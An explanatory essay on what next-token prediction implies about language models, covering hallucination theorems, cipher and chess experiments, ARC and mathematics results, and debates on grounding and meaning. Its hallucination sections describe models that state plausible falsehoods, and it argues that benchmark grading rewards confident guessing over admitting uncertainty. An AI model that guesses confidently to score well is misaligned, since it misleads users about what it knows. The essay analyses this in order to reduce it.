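LeCun also counts false statements among the errors that token-by-token models cannot avoid. A confident false statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Several theorems seem to prove that such errors are inevitable, but they define hallucination quite differently.

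Xu and colleagues, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), argue from the limits of computation in general. They imagine a function that assigns one right answer to every question, and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard method in logic for constructing something that differs from every item on a list:

1. List the successive versions of the model that training produces, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and list all possible questions, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
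2. Let the right answer to each question sᵢ be something that none of the first i versions outputs.
3. Version h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later question, and the same goes for every other version.

A program could compute these right answers, so the questions are answerable. The result covers any model that a computer can run, whatever its architecture or training data. But the proof defines the right answers so that they differ from the model's outputs. The answers to real questions, such as what the capital of France is, aren't chosen that way, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that correctly answers every question people actually ask. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain hallucinations on problems that a model is computationally able to solve, which would include birthdays.

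Declining to answer doesn't help on this definition, because "I don't know" also differs from the one right answer. This result doesn't support the conclusion in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) that outside aids such as document retrieval are indispensable, though they may be for other reasons. A computer can also run a model together with a fixed database, so the same construction produces a set of right answers that the pair fails to match.

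In reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting an input the model gets wrong can be made arbitrarily small, even though there may be infinitely many such inputs. For example, a model that is wrong about every question longer than a million words is wrong about infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ask one. For any given distribution of questions, some finite set accounts for nearly all the probability, and a large enough table could hold the answers. The proof doesn't show that anyone can collect the necessary data, but it does show that when a chatbot gets a birthday wrong, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than a limit on what can be computed.

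### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from what pre-training rewards. The model it studies receives no questions and only generates statements. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in this framework is any statement the source of the training documents could produce, and a hallucination is any other statement. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

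The main step uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of statements in a large sample that occur only once estimates the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new. This works because a statement drawn at random from the sample is new to the rest of it exactly when it occurred only once. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in the source, must assign about that much probability to new statements. If the new statements follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model cannot tell which are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, roughly 20% of the birthdays the model generates should be wrong.

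Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know", which counts as a valid answer. Hallucinations are now plausible falsehoods, whether or not anything similar appears in the training text. They relate the rate of falsehoods to an easier task, which is to tell valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two:

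$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, err is the probability that the model generates an error, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The model can be used as a classifier by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, and err_class is the error rate of that classifier.

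Both kinds of mistake such a classifier can make imply that the model generates falsehoods. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes output it. If it rejects a truth, the model gives that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. Valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, which is very little when errors greatly outnumber truths, as with birthdays, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

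For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the earlier result with explicit error terms. With a singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question appears once with an actual answer) of sr and N training examples, they show that with 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of about 19%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. The familiar rule that the two rates match is an approximation for very large samples.

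These proofs do not depend on the model's architecture. They would also apply to a model that produced whole paragraphs at once instead of token by token, if it were still fitted to the distribution of text.

### Declining to answer and looking things up

The theorem allows for "I don't know" answers, but a calibrated model has to give them about as often as they appear in the training text. They rarely appear there for birthdays, because people who write down a birthday usually know it. A model that states birthdays as readily as those people do has to guess the ones it hasn't seen.

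A developer who gives up calibration can build a model that never hallucinates. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does a program that looks up stored answers, does sums with a calculator, and declines everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can move a model away from the statistics of its training text, so their theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate for a finished chatbot.

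"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that chatbots still hallucinate because of how people grade them. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined are graded this way. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. A guess that is 90% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9, or zero, the same as declining. This explanation is about incentives and is not a theorem about what training must produce, but developers could test it by changing the scoring.

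Kalai and colleagues also say that their analysis covers models that search for documents. This is true of the general inequality, which applies to any model that assigns probabilities to answers, but not of the bound for facts seen once, which assumes that the N training examples are the model's only source of information. A model that finds the right obituary can read the date there. It may still have to guess when the search turns up nothing, and then the grading matters again.

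## What does the training task predict about strengths and limits?

The theorem about birthdays derives an error rate from what pre-training rewards. Cognitive scientists have used the training task in a similar way to predict which questions will be hard for a model, even when each question has a single right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do better on memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. For a language model, the corresponding problem is the one it was trained on, predicting the next word of internet text.

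### Predicting errors from probabilities

Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "owl" becomes "pxm". People in online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Decoding involves no guesswork, because every coded message has exactly one original. McCoy and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

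$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second measures how common that answer is in ordinary text. For anyone who has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to wrong answers, so a wrong but more common answer can score higher than the right one. GPT-4, for example, decoded a message ending in "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Suppose the first factor is 90 times larger for "owl", but "own" is a thousand times likelier in ordinary text. The model will then give "own" about 11 times the probability of "owl".

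The model doesn't have to calculate the two factors separately. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the argument at Marr's top level, which concerns the function a system computes.

Because a language model is trained to predict text, it should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text. It should also do better at tasks that are common in its training text, because it has more examples to learn from. McCoy and colleagues expected unusual inputs to matter less, since a model can often treat a new input like a familiar one. Questions about birthdays are an exception, because the model has to have seen the particular name and date.

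To vary how likely the answers were, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some of the words with odd ones, and finally shuffled the result into strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's scores fitted both predictions:

| Task | Case predicted to be easier | Score | Case predicted to be harder | Score |
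|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is shuffled words | 2% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
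| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. The low scores include a shift of 2, even though a person who can count back one letter or three can also count back two. In the sorting test, numbers serve as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%).

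GPT-4's wrong answers also fit this account. When it was poor at decoding a cipher, it often produced famous text. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy.

Counting showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but when there were 29 it also answered 30. In the published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave five models lists of words to count, and accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten. Longer lists are harder in any case, so accuracy has to be compared with both a number's size and how often it occurs in web text. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size (ignoring the sign). For Claude 3, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Accuracy followed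 frequency more closely than size in every model except Llama 3.

### What kind of prediction this is

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for a model than others, and they explicitly do not claim that a model can't handle the harder ones. They could therefore use simple prompts, as long as they treated both kinds of case alike. Better prompts might have raised the scores, so a researcher who wanted to show that a model cannot do something would have to give it the best possible chance.

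The objective is good evidence for this kind of claim because the derivation explains how the training task would produce the errors, and the experiments could have produced the opposite results. But some results don't fully match the claim. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common of the three in the web sample. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method.

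McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better at common tasks. The effects are therefore not specific to predicting one token at a time, and much of the evidence is about the training data. The models had also gone through post-training, which the researchers leave out of their analysis because they assume the much longer pre-training shaped the models more.

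### The retest on a reasoning model

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a chain of thought before answering, so the model was an early test of whether such training removes these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, though not the counting test. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about as wide.

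The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version, which uses first letters, and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses second letters. The difference returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was noticeably worse at sorting the list in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare acronyms than on the common ones, despite the nearly equal scores.

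Writing out steps can help a model, but it may still favor likely text over the correct answer. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by shifting each letter back three places. Its written reasoning was correct, but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", with a real word in place of the first nonsense word.

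*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an attempt to measure such preferences directly, using random strings of letters in place of coded messages. A random string fits all 26 possible shifts equally well, so any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

A newer model that never makes mistakes on these tasks would not refute the theory, because the theory predicts a pattern only when models make errors. A model that runs a short decoding program should also avoid the effect, if it copies the output correctly.

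### Can a model exceed the people who wrote its training text?

People also use the training task to argue for a much stricter limit, that pre-training can't make a model better than the people whose writing it learns from. They reason that pre-training rewards the model for matching that writing, so even a perfectly trained model would only match it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Scientists writing a paper's results section only have to report what happened in their experiment, but predicting that section from the earlier ones requires knowing how the experiment would turn out. Similarly, someone can produce a number followed by its prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, while a ​model predicting the factors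 has to work them out from the number. The training task therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

That is right about the task, but it doesn't show how well a trained model will do it. A model that can't factor large numbers will have a high loss when predicting their factors. Better prediction also doesn't necessarily mean better writing. To predict weak chess players' moves perfectly, a model would need a lot of information about their mistakes, but a move sampled from its predictions would still be a weak player's move.

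Even small models are better than people at the training task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

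Part of the difference comes from the format, because people don't normally think in tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. But people also did worse in a second experiment, which estimated the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens. The results show that human performance is not a ceiling on next-token prediction. They are not evidence that GPT-Neo-125M is better than people at anything else, and the model plainly can't write as well as people can.

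### Chess players and their average

Chess gives a much better test, because a player's rating measures skill separately from prediction. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, without giving them rules, a picture of the board or player ratings. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

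They did so only when the researchers changed how the software picked moves. Language models normally have a setting called temperature, τ, which reshapes the predicted probabilities before the software samples from them:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature (τ) of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that players in some position play the best move 40% of the time and each of six blunders 10% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the moves those same probabilities. It plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and almost 100% near zero.

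At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the players. Their individual mistakes cancel out because different players make different mistakes. If 60% of them made the same mistake, the model would make it every time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a human ceiling exists under certain conditions. If every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfect predictor's score at a temperature of 1 is the average of the players' scores, so it can't beat the best player. It can do so if the software gives extra weight to the most likely moves, as long as the players' errors are varied enough.

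The third model shows why variety in the training data matters. It was trained on games by players rated up to 1500 and didn't outperform them at any temperature. The moves in its data were less varied than in the other two sets, at least in positions common enough to measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Players rated 1500 may share misunderstandings, which a vote among them can't correct.

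The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, presumably ones where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

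Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious way past the ceiling in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person of exceptional insight would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from the people it has learned about. The chess experiment doesn't test this, because its models had no ratings to extrapolate from.

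### Does good prediction require a model of the source?

Sutskever's proposal rests on his broader claim in the same interview that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that year, he gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the name, a reader has to work out who did it.

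For an ideal predictor, this is largely correct. Let z stand for a possible hidden situation, such as the butler's guilt. Then

$$P(\text{next token}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_z P(z\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next token}\mid z,\text{text})$$

The ideal predictor has to give each suspect's name the probability that the clues support, so its outputs must match those of someone who weighs the evidence perfectly. (In principle, an unimaginably large table could produce the same outputs.)

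Real models are not ideal predictors, and a low average loss guarantees much less than ideal prediction would. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and the model gives each suspect an equal chance. Its loss on the single token that names the culprit is ln 8, or about 2.08, higher than that of a reader who is certain of the answer. Averaged over the book, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. If the model lowered its average loss by 0.001 by predicting punctuation better, that improvement would be nearly fifty times as large as the improvement from identifying the culprit.

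Once a model has made the easy improvements, the rest may increasingly require harder inferences of this kind. That is a good reason to expect better predictors to learn more about what lies behind the text, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular inference, as the work on parity shows.

GPT-4's results on ciphers are a counterexample to the stronger claim. Every shift cipher uses the same rule with a different number. GPT-4 came from a base model that was very good at predicting text, yet it could barely apply the rule with a shift of 2. Finding out whether a model has captured a particular source therefore requires testing the model or looking inside it, as researchers did when they found "spider" in Claude's internal state.

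### Sutton's objection about goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that prediction of this kind yields a model of the world. In a September 2025 interview, also with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen. He also said that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. In his view, no action counts as right or wrong without a goal, so the system can't learn from the results of its actions.

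This is a fair description of pre-training, but a model trained by imitation can still behave as if it had a goal. The chess models received no reward for winning, yet they played well enough to beat most of the people they imitated, because those people were trying to win. However, the models could not learn from their defeats, and Sutton's objection is strongest on this point.

Reinforcement learning supplies what Sutton says is missing, at least in training, because it scores the model's own replies. He accepted that a system searching for a mathematical proof can have a goal, but he distinguished this from learning how the physical world responds to actions, which a model can't learn from scores for correct proofs.

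### Recombination and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that a language model stores a vast number of small procedures from its training text and can only retrieve and blend them. If so, it should fail when a task requires a procedure unlike any it has stored. That prediction is hard to test without a rule for what counts as blending, since every new sentence recombines old words.

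Chollet had already designed a suitable test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old solutions should be of limited use.

For several years the results supported Chollet. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had used some of the public puzzles in training, but the test puzzles were different. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and suggested that it did so by searching through possible chains of thought. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%,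 according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

The Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so the test is also relevant to Sutton's objection. People can solve all the games. The best AI score at the launch in March 2026 was about 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The Foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

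### New results in mathematics

Mathematics provides a different test, because other people can check the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, reached by GPT-6 Astra. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between. These problems also have known answers, so solving them doesn't produce new mathematics.

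OpenAI claims to have gone further. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check rules out a gap in the proof, but people must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check them.

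A new theorem with a checked proof can't be a copy of something in the training text. Its proof may still consist entirely of familiar steps, as most human proofs do. Calling this recombination therefore doesn't identify a limit that separates these systems from mathematicians.

These results are much weaker evidence about pre-training, because reasoning models such as o3 have also had reinforcement learning and write long chains of thought. Some systems also use tools or special software, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 fits the view that next-token training with direct answers was not enough for ARC-AGI-1, but doesn't prove that view, since the two models differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same puzzles, computing time and tools. The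 chess models come closer to isolating the effect of next-token training, and they played consistently without their teachers' individual mistakes.

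## What does training on text alone rule out?

The chess models learned from written records of games and never saw a board. The base models behind the first ChatGPT also learned everything from text, and some critics argue that such training cannot teach a model what words mean, however well it predicts them. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020):

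1. Meaning relates words to something outside language.
2. A model trained on text receives only words.
3. No system can learn a relation if it has access to only one side of it.
4. So a model trained on text cannot learn meaning.

Millière and Buckner explain that the "something outside language" is mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. These intentions are usually about things in the world.

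Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it excels at noticing patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It may manage small talk, but if A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use sticks for defence, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. It also couldn't pick out a coconut if it came ashore, even if it had always used the word correctly.

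The prediction about what text-trained systems can write soon failed, as the first ChatGPT could give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model is trained on countless accounts of bears and sticks. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, since a system might give good advice without its words being about anything. Researchers were divided on that claim in a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). About half of the language-technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

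### "Stochastic parrots"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* claims that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by the probabilities with which they combine and not by meaning. Much of the paper is about harms, such as the energy that training uses, the biases in huge collections of web text, and readers' habit of assuming that fluent text comes from somebody who means it.

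Unlike those warnings, the claim about stitching depends on how the model works, so it needs evidence from inside trained models. Without that evidence, using the name risks the redescription fallacy. In the "spider" experiment, Claude used a concept that it never output, which counts against a simple version of the claim.

Opinion at the time was less settled than the popularity of the phrase suggests. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that the best models still lapsed into parrot-like incoherence. But they thought it might be premature to rule out understanding in future models, because they knew of no definitive reason why it was impossible.

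### A proof about a hidden number

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of the argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Bender and Koller had doubted that a system could learn what programs do from source code alone. One reply is that programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", which pass only if the two sides have the same value, so the code contains clues about its results.

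Merrill and colleagues give the learner an idealized form of these clues. It can make any finite number of queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answers are always true. It must then turn each expression into a representation. From two representations, another program must be able to determine without error whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both can occur.

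If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, the learner can give expressions with equal values the same representation. It searches all possible strings in a fixed order for the first one with the same value as the given expression, and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. "2+6" and "4+4" therefore get the same representation, even though the learner has never seen eight objects.

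Learning meaning from text alone becomes a problem when an expression's value can change with the context, as it does for variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs check whether a number n is less than a constant M. Each language has its own M, which the learner doesn't know, and in one language M is infinite. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and finds that n is always less than M. Then M could be infinite or 1,001, and the learner will treat those two languages alike even though they differ when n is 1,001. Asking about more values doesn't settle whether M is infinite, because M could still be a larger finite number.

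The theorem is correct, but it seems to be about finite evidence more than about text. Someone who could run the programs and watch the results but couldn't look up M would have the same problem. The standard of success is also extremely strict. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a binary search solves the problem, taking about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They expect a similar result to hold for natural language but acknowledge that they haven't proved one.

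### Traces of the world in words

Line 3 of Bender and Koller's argument assumes that words carry too little information about what lies outside language. But the surroundings of the people who wrote the training text affected what they wrote. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of colours. "Red" may appear near "orange" more often than near "green" because the first two colours are more alike. Word order also carries information, since people tend to describe events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

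Several experiments show that models pick up such traces. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' internal vectors for colour words with a standard map of how similar the colours look to people, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes (amounts of red, green and blue), and it then produced good codes for other colours. Web pages list many colour codes, so memory may explain part of this result. Memory is less likely to explain another of their results, in which GPT-3 learned words for directions in a small grid made of text characters and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grid.

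These experiments suggest a reply to the coconut problem. The octopus cannot find a coconut at first, but if someone showed it a few other fruits and named them, it might identify the coconut using what it had learned from text about how fruits differ. It could therefore learn much of the structure from text and need pointing for only a few links. It would not learn the whole relation from text, but it would learn far more than line 3 allows.

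### Does meaning need reference?

Line 1 is also open to challenge. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus example assumes that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to, which they say is untrue of many words. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible one, and would recognize one made of glass or one that exists only online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

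According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

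They don't claim that text supplies everything. Reference is one part of the meaning of some words, and the octopus lacks other parts too, such as what a coconut looks like. This makes meaning a matter of degree, so asking whether a model grasps meaning becomes asking which parts of it the model has.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a serious difficulty for theories that explain meaning by relations among concepts alone. Many different networks of concepts could be internally consistent, so something else has to connect a network with this world rather than another with the same structure. If someone swapped "east" and "west" on every map and in every description of a journey, the relations among places would stay coherent, but travellers would go the wrong way. The difficulty doesn't arise for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning is plausibly just their logical role.

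A second reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning does involve reference, but reference doesn't require direct contact with the thing referred to. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their use of the term goes back, through books and other speakers, to people who have. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the words in a model's output may refer in the same way, through the history of the words in its training text, even if the model has no access to that history.

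The comparison with people who learn about uranium from books is a good reply to the claim that reference needs personal contact. It shows less about understanding, since a person can refer to uranium while knowing almost nothing about it. It is also incomplete, because these people have seen and handled many other things, while a text-only model depends on other people's contact with everything it refers to.

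### When an internal map is about the world

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a map inside a model isn't about colours or cities just because it matches the relations between them, since such matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't be representing asteroids.

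Williams requires that the system's processing depend on the map, and that the map's match with the world help explain why the system succeeds at its task. There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that language models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" partly by adding a particular vector to their internal state. When they added the same vector while a model was processing "China", it tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the vector is at best part of the mechanism.

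The second requirement is harder to test because the map might match patterns of word use that resemble the world. These patterns differ from the world where people often mention a country with a city that isn't its capital, as with Australia and Sydney. Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal map towards the true geography or towards the word patterns, and comparing how much each change helps. Chen and colleagues ran roughly half of this test in 2023. When they pushed a model's internal state for a city away from the city's true location, the model became worse at naming the country. But they didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing a map of word patterns.

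The test also needs a standard of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard. "Warsaw" would be a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" but still a good prediction of what people write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, holds that the model's training history determines which standard applies. Pre-training rewards likely text. When people later reward truthful replies, the training strengthens internal states partly because they carry correct information about the world. On this account, those states acquire the function of representing the world, and they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer.

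One problem is that raters reward what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also reward "Warsaw", so the training arguably selects for agreement with the raters rather than for truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may often be wrong and still have its function. A prey animal's alarm is about predators even if it is often triggered when none are there. That answers an objection about accuracy, but not the worry that the function was agreement from the start. The worry is weaker for training that runs a program and checks the result, since the result doesn't depend on what raters believe.

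This dispute is about whether a model's internal states refer to anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave aside whether the model understands language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but denies that they have solved the problem.

### A board inside a network

The board game Othello gives a much cleaner test of whether a system can recover a hidden situation from sequences of symbols. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in about 20 million randomly generated games. The network received each move only as a token for a square, without the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication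 that the tokens stood for places.

Othello-GPT learned to choose legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01%. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy still made almost no errors on the missing games.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal vectors. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on a network with random weights. Most importantly, they altered the vectors so that a chosen disc appeared to have changed colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine"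 or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players.

So a network can recover and use something that never appears in its data. This is strong evidence against line 3 as a general principle. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board. A newspaper article doesn't determine the state of the world in this way. A critic can also reply that a board game is itself a formal system, so the network has only mapped one set of symbols to another. In a later post on their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may be enough for reference in such rule-bound domains, but they are more tentative about ordinary text.

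Later work also raised doubts about how coherent these internal models are. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same situation, and differently when they don't. A network trained on random Othello games did well, but one trained on real tournament games did badly, even though it also chose legal moves nearly every time. Transformers that the group trained on Manhattan taxi routes gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their outputs included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

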